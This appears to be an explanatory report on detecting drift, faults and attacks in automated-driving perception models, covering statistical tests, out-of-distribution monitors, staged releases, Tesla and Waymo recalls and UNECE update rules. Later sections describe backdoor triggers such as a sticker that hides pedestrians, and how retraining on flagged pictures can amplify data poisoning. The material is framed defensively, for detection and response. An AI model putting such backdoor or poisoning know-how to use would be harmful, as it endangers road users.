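A picture contains millions of numbers, so engineers usually compare features, the scores that the model calculates along the way, such as "upright shape" in the toy detector. The carmaker stores the values of a feature for a set of reference pictures, and the car compares them with the values it gets on the road. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this with a single number:

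D = the largest value of |F_stored(x) − F_live(x)|

F(x) is the share of values at or below x. Suppose the feature measures contrast. Five stored pictures have the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and five pictures from a snowy morning have 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.75. At x = 0.45, F_stored is 0 and F_live is 3/5. This gap of 0.6 is the largest at any point, so D is 0.6.

A gap of 0.6 or more arises by chance about 36% of the time when there are only five pictures on each side. With 100 on each side, chance produces a gap above 0.19 only about 5% of the time. With a million, that 5% threshold falls to 0.002, so the test detects even harmless differences, such as a few more trips to the airport. Engineers therefore often require a minimum gap as well. Consecutive video pictures are nearly identical, so 100 in a row contain much less information than 100 from different streets.

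The car has to collect a group of pictures, called a window, before it can run such a test. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial pictures. The methods generally detected the change more often with larger windows, although one did well with only 16 pictures. If a car saved a picture every ten seconds to keep the pictures reasonably different, a window of 64 would take nearly 11 minutes to fill.

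Road tests provide some evidence that these comparisons find changes that matter. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared learned features from successive periods of road tests with automated vehicles. The differences came from more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks or similar changes that made the cars slow down at the same place. After a correction for such differences, driving statistics from the first period matched those of two later periods to within 1%. A carmaker could use the same approach to check whether a new model is worse or was just used on harder roads.

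The choice of stored pictures also matters. If the Norwegian carmaker used only pictures from June, it would get an alarm every December, and engineers would soon ignore the alarms. It could store a separate set for each season, but it would first need a full year of data.

A test that looks at one feature at a time can also miss a change in how features combine. In daylight, bright scenes tend to have strong shadows and dark scenes weak ones. A floodlit building site at night is dark with strong shadows, so each value is normal and only the combination is unusual. The Mahalanobis distance deals with this case by measuring how far a picture is from the average while allowing for how the features normally vary together. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) shows more generally that commonly used detectors miss some kinds of drift.

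### Confidence and unfamiliar objects

A car can also check each picture separately, without waiting for a window. The simplest signal is the model's confidence. If the toy detector's average score for pedestrians falls from 0.95 in clear weather to 0.6 in fog, it still finds them, but its scores are getting close to the threshold of 0.5.

A model's confidence is a poor guide when something unfamiliar resembles something familiar. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a traffic-sign recogniser with 41 classes on the kind of small computer used in vehicles. The recogniser correctly labelled one unfamiliar type of direction board as "unknown", but it confidently misclassified another that had the same blue background, white text and proportions as the direction signs in its training data.

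Engineers therefore build separate detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one that examines every pixel of a street scene. The researchers pasted objects from other photographs into ordinary street pictures and trained a small network to tell the pasted pixels from the rest. If the network gives a pixel an 80% probability of being unfamiliar, the pixel's score is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, while a 20% probability gives a score of 0.25. The training also makes the network's estimates less certain for inputs that have few similar examples in the training data.

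When the researchers set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels, the detector also flagged 2.5% of familiar ones, averaged over five public benchmarks. The same network with ordinary training flagged 4.4%. The paper reports the detector's average as the lowest of all the methods it compares, but most of the others have results on fewer benchmarks. It lists an average of 3.52% for another method, UNO, although the four results it lists for UNO average 2.4%. On those four benchmarks, the detector averages 2.8%, slightly worse than UNO, which used more training data.

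In a picture with 2 million pixels, a rate of 2.5% means up to 50,000 false alarms. A car would have to ignore scattered pixels and react only to connected patches in its path. The paper describes the extra computing as negligible, but that presumably assumes the car already runs the large vision model that supplies the features, and many cars may not.

Changes that affect the whole picture can be harder to recognise. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested a method for separating driving pictures taken in bad conditions from normal ones. Given one of each, the method would rank the bad-weather picture as more unusual about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

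Almansour and Tonguz found that detectors did much worse with subtle changes. They trained a model on one collection of aerial pictures and tested it on another with the same types of scene, and its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six single-picture detectors took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre GPU, but to catch 95% of the new pictures, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. The pictures were not of driving, but the results show that a detector that can spot a cow on the road may be nearly useless against a gradual change in the scenery.

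### When the road supplies the answer

For some models, the right answer becomes available a few seconds after the prediction. A trajectory model, for example, predicts where other road users will go. If it predicts that a cyclist will be 10 metres ahead in three seconds and she is actually 12 metres ahead, the car can measure the 2-metre error by itself.

One large error proves little, but a series of moderately large ones suggests that something has changed. The running-sum test known as CUSUM adds up the evidence:

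S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(g(e_t) ÷ f(e_t)))

S_t is the sum after step t, and e_t is the latest error. f(e_t) is the likelihood of such an error in normal conditions, and g(e_t) is its likelihood after the change. The sum rises when the error fits the changed conditions better and falls, but never below 0, when it fits normal conditions better. The car raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen threshold.

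Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, centred on 1 metre in normal conditions and on 2 metres after the change. The logarithm then simplifies to the error minus 1.5.

| Error (metres) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes at the sixth error. If the 2.4 had been a single bad prediction, two errors of 1 metre would have brought the sum back to 0.

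*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) adapts this test to driving. Guo and Su found that prediction errors fall into two groups, a low one typical of steady motorway traffic and a high one more common at busy junctions. A single threshold is therefore too strict for one setting or too lax for the other, so their version estimates which group the latest error belongs to and uses a separate threshold for each.

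On recorded traffic from three public collections, the detector took 8.2 steps on average to detect a change when it was given in advance the distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 steps when it wasn't. It needed 5.1 milliseconds of computing, compared with 38.7 for a deep ensemble, which runs several models and measures how much their outputs differ.

The false-alarm rate was about 0.035. By the paper's definition, that means one false alarm every 29 steps, or every 14 seconds if a step lasts half a second, which is too often for any driver to accept. In another of Guo and Su's tests, on simulated sequences, false alarms came only every 2,200 to 3,000 steps, so the rate depends on the settings. The changes were also artificial, because Guo and Su altered the recorded movements from a known moment to cause large errors. Real drift may build up more slowly. *Forecasting the Past*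 (2026) tests its own detector on more natural changes, using traffic from two cities that were not in the training data and conditions of rain, sleet and snow.

Our pedestrian detector lacks this help, because a person it misses in one image appears in its later outputs only if it detects them in another.

### Sensors that disagree, people who vanish and drivers who take over

A second model can partly replace the missing answers. Suppose a camera model and a laser model each miss 2% of pedestrians. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same person in only 0.04% of cases, and when only one misses, their disagreement reveals the error. If both have trouble with the same people, for example because their training data contained few wheelchair users, they may agree and both be wrong.

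In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) built this kind of check into a Volkswagen ID.3. One model lists the objects it detects in camera images, and another lists those it detects with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The car calculates a safe zone around itself from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It compares only the objects inside that zone, which avoids alarms about distant objects that only one sensor can detect. If the two lists differ too much in the type, distance or size of an object, the monitor raises an alarm.

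Researchers from Clausthal University of Technology tested the car in a parking lot by putting a box with a poster of a car in its path. The camera model detected a truck, the LiDAR model detected no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop when the box entered the safe zone. With only two models, the monitor can't determine which one is wrong. The full design uses several and excludes any whose output differs from the majority's.

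A separate anomaly monitor detects scenes that the training data did not cover. It uses methods such as an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and redraw familiar images. The autoencoder redraws unfamiliar things badly, so the monitor uses the difference between the original and the copy as its alarm signal. In the parking lot, the monitor flagged a person lying on the ground, and the car stopped and saved the recording. After the researchers retrained the perception model with that recording, the model recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. The second scene was nearly the same as the first, so this result doesn't show that the model would recognise other people lying down.

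The design also has the car switch to simple geometric rules in unfamiliar scenes. These rules group laser points and treat a rectangle of a certain size as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. Aslam and colleagues didn't test this switch. They describe their evaluation as qualitative, tested each monitor separately, and give no false-alarm rate. Extensive vehicle testing is mentioned in the abstract, but the paper describes only these two scenarios. They are a useful demonstration on a real car, but they don't show how often it would brake for no reason on a public road.

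A single model's answers can also contradict each other. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a published monitor that checks for objects of an abnormal size or in an abnormal place, labels that flip between pictures and objects that suddenly disappear. If our detector finds a pedestrian in ten pictures, loses him in the eleventh and finds him again in the twelfth, the eleventh answer is almost certainly wrong, because a person can't disappear for a thirtieth of a second. But some disappearances are real, as when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, and a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every picture causes no contradiction.

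Driver takeovers are especially useful because they give some information about the right answer. After the change to the bus-lane marking, the pictures and the model's confidence would look normal, but drivers would keep steering out of the bus lane at the same spots. The signal is crude because drivers also take over when they are impatient or want to stop for coffee. Even when a takeover is justified, it doesn't show which of the car's models was wrong.

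Fully automated cars have no driver to take over. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Waymo, which operates such cars, uses a "critic" model to flag poor driving, drawing on more than 100 million autonomous miles. A critic can examine far more driving than people could, but it is also a learned model, and its standard for good driving can become outdated.

### A parking service that changed overnight

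A software update can cause drift. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied an automated parking service at the University of Stuttgart. Four small driverless vehicles park themselves with the help of seven programs on a central server. The researchers recorded each program's processor and memory use every second, then installed a real update that changed how the service schedules its work.

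One method raised an alarm only when three tests agreed. The Page–Hinkley test, a running-sum test closely related to CUSUM, checks for a lasting change in the average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions and signals drift only when its statistic, D, is above 0.15. The Mahalanobis test counts measurements whose combination of values is unusual.

| Test | Before the update | After the update |
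|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley | 4.47 | 7.33 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov D | 0.1475 | 0.2234 |
| Share of unusual measurements (Mahalanobis) | 41% | 60% |

The joint alarm came about ten minutes after the update. Requiring all three tests to agree makes false alarms less likely but delays real ones. Weiß and colleagues chose this trade-off because an alarm prompts an engineer to consider retraining. The figures from before the update suggest this caution was justified, since D was already just below its limit and 41% of the measurements counted as unusual under a rule that should flag about 1% of well-behaved data.

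The study covers one update to one service, so it can't show how often the alarm would be wrong. It also monitored server software, not the vehicles' perception, so we can't infer from the ten minutes how long a car would take to detect snow. Its most useful lesson for a carmaker is that monitoring can become outdated too. The learned system that Weiß and colleagues used to find faults in the service got worse after the update. Its F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms and is 1 when perfect, fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Retraining with the correct labels raised it to 0.65. Similarly, version 12 of our detector produces different feature values from version 11, so the carmaker has to replace the stored reference values when it replaces the detector.

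### An unusual picture is not always a wrong answer

Most of these methods look for unusual inputs, but the carmaker wants to know whether the model is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's wrong answers it catches. In their experiments on popular datasets, very good results at spotting unusual inputs gave a false impression of safety and did not show which monitor was best at catching errors.

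A model can handle an unusual input correctly and fail on a familiar one. Our detector may recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume even if its training data contained no such example. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that models often misclassify some of their own training examples. Hodge and colleagues give three examples with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside what a European car was designed for. A rare European sign may be missing from what the model learned because the data contained few examples. Another sign may be in the data, but the model never learned it because of how the engineers set up the training. A monitor that compares pictures with the training data could flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it would treat the last one as normal.

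Suppose a car takes 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are unusual. The detector is wrong on 20% of the unusual pictures and on 1% of the familiar ones. A monitor flags 95% of the unusual pictures and 2.5% of the familiar ones, whether or not the detector is right.

| | Pictures | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Total pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 100 | 20 | 19 | 95 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 99 | About 2 | About 248 |

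The monitor catches nearly all the unusual pictures but only about 21 of the 119 errors. More than 90% of its 343 alarms are for pictures the detector got right, so making an emergency stop for each alarm would be dangerous. The alarms are still useful for choosing which pictures to upload, because about 6% of flagged pictures contain an error, compared with 1.2% of all pictures.

The objection is therefore strongest when such a monitor is the only protection while driving. It is weaker for detecting drift, where the carmaker wants to know whether the share of unusual pictures is rising and can check some by hand. For either purpose, Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

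### How many labelled cases it takes

To find out whether the error rate itself has risen, the carmaker needs some right answers. Engineers can label a random sample of cases, where a case might be one picture of a crossing, and count the mistakes. If the error rate was p₀ and they want to detect a rise to p₁, the number of cases they need is approximately:

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

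The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, the formula gives (0.1637 + 0.0917)² ÷ 0.002², or about 16,300 cases. The engineers would expect 163 errors in those cases at the old rate and 196 at the new rate. They would raise the alarm at 184 or more.

If each car supplies 100 cases a day, one car needs 163 days to collect 16,300 cases, and the snow will have melted by then. A fleet of 1,000 cars needs about 4 hours. This gives the carmaker a large advantage over any single car, but somebody still has to label the cases, which takes about 136 hours at 30 seconds each.

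The formula also assumes that the carmaker knows the old rate exactly. If the carmaker estimates both rates from samples of equal size, it needs about 33,600 cases from before the change and as many from after it. A carmaker that ran a fresh test at the 5% significance level every 4 hours would get a false alarm about every three days, so it would have to set a stricter limit or use a running sum designed for continuous monitoring.

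An average over the whole fleet can hide a serious local problem. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 cars still have an error rate of 1%, but ten cars in a snowy northern district have a rate of 21%. The fleet's average rises to only 1.2%, as in the example. If the engineers sort the same 16,300 cases by district, about 163 come from those ten cars, with about 34 errors instead of the usual one or two.

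## Was it an attack or a changed world, and what should the fleet do?

Suppose ten cars in the north of Norway report on the same morning that their pedestrian detectors are behaving oddly. The carmaker can't tell from the alarms alone whether to wait, retrain the model, repair something else or look for an attacker. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a shopping website, where a sudden drop in page visits by younger users triggers the same alert whatever the cause. If the cause is an advertising campaign for older customers, the drop is harmless. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If somebody has changed the format of the incoming data, engineers need to repair the software that handles it.

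In cars, an unusual input may also be an attack. Naveed and colleagues point out that out-of-distribution inputs include new objects, noise, drifted data and malicious inputs, so an alarm for unusual pictures doesn't show which of these triggered it.

### Combining the hash with the pattern of alarms

The carmaker can narrow down the causes by considering the alarms together with the hash of the weights in memory. A matching hash is evidence only if malicious software could not have influenced the measurement.

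| Hash and alarms | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Failed hash on one car | Memory or storage fault; unfinished update; alteration by the owner or by malicious software | Save the altered blocks, reload the signed file and measure again; look for the same hash in other cars |
| Intact weights, alarms in one region | Weather, roadworks or new signs; objects placed to fool the model | Label a sample of local pictures; check whether the alarms cover a district or a single junction |
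| Intact weights, alarms wherever a new version runs | Poor training or conversion; a mismatch with other software; outdated reference values in the monitor; tampering before signing | Run the old and new versions on the same recorded pictures, first on a test bench and then in a car |
| Intact weights, rare failures on similar inputs | A gap in the training data; a backdoor | Remove the suspected object from the pictures, add it to others and compare the answers |

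Engineers should examine a failed hash before calling it an attack. A hash tree lets them find the altered blocks and compare them with the signed ones. A single flipped bit in an unimportant weight is probably a memory error, whereas 60 changed weights that all affect pedestrian detection suggest that somebody chose them. A 10 GB model has 80 billion bits, so two cars are very unlikely to have the same random flip. If 300 cars report the same wrong hash, the cause is either malicious software or a bug in the update.

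For the other patterns, engineers need to know what else was happening. They could explain many alarms with little effort by checking a list of recent releases, snowfall, roadworks and new signs. Leest and colleagues found that companies often leave this information in chat messages and personal notes, where the engineer who receives the next alarm won't find it.

### Why most alarms in a large fleet are false

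Suppose the carmaker has 100,000 cars and an attacker has altered the model in one of them. A monitor that watches the model's outputs has a 90% chance each day of raising an alarm in the altered car. It also raises a false alarm in one in every 1,000 healthy cars each day.

The 99,999 healthy cars produce about 100 false alarms a day, and the altered car produces an average of 0.9 genuine ones. Only about 0.9% of alarms are therefore genuine (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100)). Engineers would have to investigate about 112 alarms to find each genuine one, even though the monitor correctly clears about 99.9% of healthy cars. They may well stop taking the alarms seriously, which Leest and colleagues call alert fatigue.

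The same monitor is much more useful against a widespread attack. If malicious software had altered 1,000 cars, the monitor would raise 900 genuine alarms and 99 false ones, so about 90% of the alarms would be genuine.

The carmaker could also wait until a car raises an alarm two days in a row. If false alarms are unrelated from day to day, an average of 0.1 healthy cars and 0.81 altered ones would do so, and the share of alarms that are genuine would rise to 89%. This delays the response by a day and misses the altered car 19% of the time. The improvement is smaller in practice, because a healthy car that raises an alarm in today's snow will probably do so again tomorrow.

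Hash checks have this problem less, because their false alarms come only from faults such as an unfinished update. A single failed check in 100,000 cars therefore deserves attention the same day.

### A trigger in one picture in ten million

If a carmaker unknowingly signs a model that contains a backdoor, the model passes every hash check, so the carmaker has to find the backdoor through the model's mistakes. Suppose the model has an error rate of 1% and the trigger appears in one picture in ten million. In ten million pictures, the model makes about 100,000 ordinary mistakes and one extra mistake from the trigger, while chance alone typically changes the number of mistakes by about 300. The trigger raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.00001%. By the sample-size formula used for drift, engineers would need about 6 trillion labelled pictures to detect that rise.

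Yet the fleet meets the trigger often. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and take 30 pictures a second, they take 10.8 billion pictures a day, of which about 1,080 contain the trigger. If the trigger stays in view for two seconds each time, the fleet meets it about 18 times a day.

Engineers therefore have to start from individual failures, such as driver takeovers, false braking or disagreements between sensors, and group them by what was in view. Suppose half of the 18 encounters end in a takeover and the fleet has 5,000 takeovers a day. The trigger is then present in only 0.18% of takeovers, but that is 18,000 times its share of ordinary pictures. The comparison works only if the grouping method counts the trigger, which might be a small yellow sticker.

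Once engineers suspect the sticker, they can edit it out of the failed pictures and into pictures that the detector handled correctly. If the pedestrian disappears from the results whenever the sticker is present, they have found a trigger, but they still don't know whether somebody planted it deliberately. The model may have learned that a sticker means nobody is there because the training data happened to include many pictures of stickers on lamp posts with nobody nearby. To find out, engineers have to trace the training pictures with stickers back to whoever supplied and labelled them. The carmaker should withdraw the model either way, but it needs the answer before deciding whether to keep the supplier.

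### Trying a new model before it drives

In shadow mode, the car runs a new model alongside the old one, but only the old one controls the car. Both models receive the same pictures, and the car saves the ones they disagree on. A car without enough memory for both models may have to record the pictures and run the new model on them later.

Suppose the models disagree about 1,000 pedestrians, and engineers find that the new model was right 700 times and the old one 300 times. The new model is better on average, but if 40 of the 300 people it got wrong were using wheelchairs, the carmaker should not release it. The stopping rule should therefore cover particular groups and conditions as well as the total, and the carmaker should write it down before the test begins. The rule should also require a minimum amount of driving at night and in snow, because a shadow test in June reveals little about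 how the model will perform in December.

Shadow mode misses mistakes that both models make, since they cause no disagreement. It also can't show what would have happened if the new model had been in control. If the old model brakes for a cyclist earlier than the new model would have, the new model is never tested in the situation its later braking would have caused. A backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear during the test also stays hidden.

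In a staged release, the new model controls only a few cars at first. Suppose the old version causes one false emergency stop per 50,000 hours of driving, and the new version has a fault that raises this to one per 10,000 hours. Each car drives for an hour a day, and each stage lasts a week.

| Cars in the stage | Hours driven | Rule | Chance of stopping a sound release | Chance of stopping the faulty one |
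|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 700 | Stop after one false stop | 1% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | Stop after one false stop | 13% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 70,000 | Stop after four false stops | 5% | 92% |

The faulty version would usually pass the 100-car stage, which is useful mainly for finding severe or frequent faults. A larger stage is better at finding rare faults but exposes more people to them.

Dataplicity, a company that manages software on embedded devices, advises operators to ask what failed, on which devices, out of how many, and whether the failures are concentrated in one type of hardware or one group of customers. These questions also apply to cars, since twelve failures mean something different among 1,000 cars than among 50,000. The choice of cars matters too, because a first stage with employees' cars in Oslo won't reveal a problem on unlit roads in the north. An attacker who knows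 the trigger of a backdoor can wait to use it until every car has the new version.

### How Tesla withdrew a release within two days

Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to a limited group of early-access customers. Claims Journal (2021) identifies it as version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system. The next morning, customers began reporting false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety.

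Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it disabled the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored the nearest available earlier software, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. When Tesla filed its report on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the correction.

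The cause was a software fault, and nothing in the filing suggests an attack. When a car woke from certain low-power modes, two chips could lose contact with each other. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and produced wrong speeds for other vehicles. A hash of the weights would presumably have matched the expected value, because the problem was in how the software ran the networks. Engineers could have missed the fault if they had checked only the weights or tested only a car that was already awake.

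Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Disabling automatic emergency braking left cars with less protection until the correction arrived, so it made sense only because the system might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision.

### Limiting the damage and keeping the evidence

The carmaker should first stop the problem from spreading. If it suspects a release, it cancels pending installations, as Tesla did. If it suspects one car, it stops accepting that car's contributions to shared training and blocks the suspect computer's messages to the brakes and steering as soon as the driver has taken over. The computer still needs one restricted connection to receive a repair.

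The carmaker can then restrict the function to conditions in which it still works. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, did this after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the fault. While its engineers worked on a correction, Waymo tightened the weather limits for its service and updated the cars' maps. All affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. In Norway, the carmaker could disable automated driving in snow and leave it available on dry roads.

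If the function is needed everywhere, the car can fall back to a simpler system. The design by Aslam and colleagues switches to geometric rules and brings in a remote operator if the car can't resolve the problem alone. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, steer the car remotely or send someone to it. The car becomes responsible for its own safety again only after the operator confirms the problem is over. Most family cars have no such operator, so the driver has to take over. A fallback that needs LiDAR also won't work in a car with only cameras.

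Reloading the signed weights is quick, but it overwrites the evidence, and switching off the computer also erases its working memory. The car should therefore stop using the suspect model and save the evidence before reloading. If the hash tree points to ten altered 1 MB blocks, the car can save those 10 MB instead of all 10 GB, along with the failed measurement, the list of installed versions and the last few seconds of pictures and outputs. It should store them where the suspect computer can't change them.

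The carmaker should revoke a key only when the evidence points to that key. A failed hash doesn't, because someone can alter the weights without signing anything. A validly signed file that the carmaker never approved suggests a stolen signing key or an intruder who can request signatures. Revoking that key would also make cars that check signatures at every start reject their genuine model, unless the carmaker delivers a new signature for that model together with the revocation. The new signed manifest is small, and cars don't have to download the weights again.

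### Returning to version 11 when the counter only rises

Suppose the carmaker finds a serious fault in version 12 of the pedestrian detector and wants to return to version 11. Uptane acknowledges that a carmaker may need to do this if the latest update proves less reliable. But version 11 has release counter 5 and version 12 has counter 6, so cars with version 12 will refuse the old release.

The carmaker can instead release the old weights as version 13. It signs new metadata with a higher version number and gives the release a counter of 7. The weights file still has the same hash as in version 11, but every car treats the release as new. Cars would also accept a counter of 6, but a thief with the Director's keys could then reinstall the faulty version 12. With a counter of 7, a car that has installed version 13 rejects version 12.

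The carmaker also has to make sure the old weights still work with the rest of the car. Version 12 needed version 7 of the braking software, so engineers have to test the old detector with that version or replace the braking software too. They also have to restore the old reference values in the drift monitor. If a car still has a copy of version 11 in its second storage area, it needs only the new metadata and can switch within minutes.

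Returning to an old model also brings back its faults. Version 11 often missed people in dark coats, so returning to it makes sense only if the new fault is worse. If the fault is a backdoor in the public base model, both versions may contain it, and the carmaker will have to disable the function or use a model with a different origin.

### Waymo's repairs in 2025 and 2026

The first repair of a fault may not be enough, even when the cause is known. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo issued a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software determined that they were blocking the bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first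 known case was on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded that event, but engineers identified the cause only in October, when they analysed a rise in such cases. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. As in Tesla's case, the filing describes a software fault and mentions no attack.

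NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December, Waymo said its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

In January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Neither a hash check nor a retrained model would have corrected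 the assistant's answer, so investigators need a record of the query and the answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the repair was adequate, because most of the reported incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. That doesn't prove the original fault remained, since the period after the repair was much longer than the one before, and some cases may have had other causes, such as a wrong answer from an assistant. But a complete fix for the school-bus problem should have left very few incidents, so Waymo's confidence in December 2025 looks premature.

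Freeway construction zones caused similar trouble. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April 2026 after its cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, and lifted the restrictions after making operational changes. In May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It updated the software of all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November, California barred the cars from its freeways and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it announced another recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

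Waymo owns its cars, so it can restrict a function or update the whole fleet without asking customers. A carmaker that sells its cars may have to wait for some owners to install a fix.

### When retraining teaches the attack

Aslam and colleagues retrained their model on pictures that the monitors flagged. This is a reasonable response to snow or a new sign, but it can make an attack worse because some of those pictures may come from the attacker. Leest and colleagues warn that data breaking the expected rules may be a sign of poisoning.

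Selecting unusual pictures also increases the attacker's share of the data. In our fleet, 100 pictures of staged scenes would make up about one in every 100 million of a day's pictures. If the monitors select 10,000 pictures for retraining and all 100 are among them, the attacker supplies 1% of the selection. Those 100 could be enough for an attack like the one by Feng and colleagues, even when mixed into a training set of a million pictures.

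Automatic labelling can also pass a backdoor from one model to the next. If the current model has a backdoor and labels the new pictures, it will label a picture of a pedestrian with the trigger as an empty street, and the next model will learn the same mistake. A carmaker can reduce this risk by keeping flagged pictures separate until people have labelled them, and by limiting how many pictures can come from one car or place. It can then train one model with the new pictures and one without, and examine every case where only the first misses a pedestrian.

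## What do vehicle rules require of model updates and monitoring?

Suppose the carmaker has retrained our pedestrian detector on carefully labelled pictures and wants to release it as version 14. In Norway, as in the EU, a public authority must examine a type of vehicle before a carmaker may sell it, which is called type approval. A retrained detector can make cars behave differently from the ones the authority examined, so the carmaker must check whether the approval still covers the updated cars.

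### Cybersecurity and monitoring under Regulation 155

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), an authority first checks the carmaker's cybersecurity management system, the processes the company uses to find and treat risks. These processes must cover a vehicle type from development until the last car of that type is off the road. The certificate for the system is valid for at most three years. For each vehicle type, the authority then checks the risk assessment and other documents, and tests a sample of the protective measures on a real vehicle.

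Carmakers must monitor their vehicles continually, including cars that customers already own. They must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy rights, particularly on consent. At least once a year, the carmaker must report the results to the authority, including any new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and the carmaker may then also lose its type approval.

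These duties under Regulation 155 concern attacks. If 300 cars have the same maliciously altered weights, the manufacturer should include that in its annual report. If the detector misses pedestrians because of unusual snow, the regulation doesn't require a report, because nobody has attacked the car. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe" but doesn't set a number of days.

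### Updates and version numbers under Regulation 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) came into force on 22 January 2021. The software company itemis points out that it covers workshop updates as well as over-the-air ones. The regulation defines software to include both digital data and instructions, and it counts a change of configuration parameters as an update. A new weights file is therefore a software update, although neither regulation mentions machine learning.

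The carmaker also needs a certified management system for updates, and the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021) gives the same three-year limit for this certificate. Before each update, the carmaker must identify the vehicles that will receive it, confirm that it is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects safety or any approved system. It must protect the update against tampering and keep records of the software versions, with data such as hashes for checking them. A design like Uptane can help the carmaker meet these duties, but the regulation does not require a particular design. For over-the-air updates, the carmaker must also inform the vehicle's user and ensure that the car can return to the previous version or enter a safe state if the update fails.

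Regulation 156 also introduced the RXSWIN, an identification number for the software that matters to a particular approval. The X stands for the number of the regulation. Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking, so the identifier for that software would be R152SWIN. According to itemis, the carmaker must be able to show at any time which software versions belong to an RXSWIN.

The software identification number (RXSWIN) has to change only if an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two detectors with different weights can therefore share an RXSWIN. An inspector who reads the number from the car learns which approved configuration the car has, but needs the carmaker's records and hashes to identify the exact AI model.

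### Where the rules are binding

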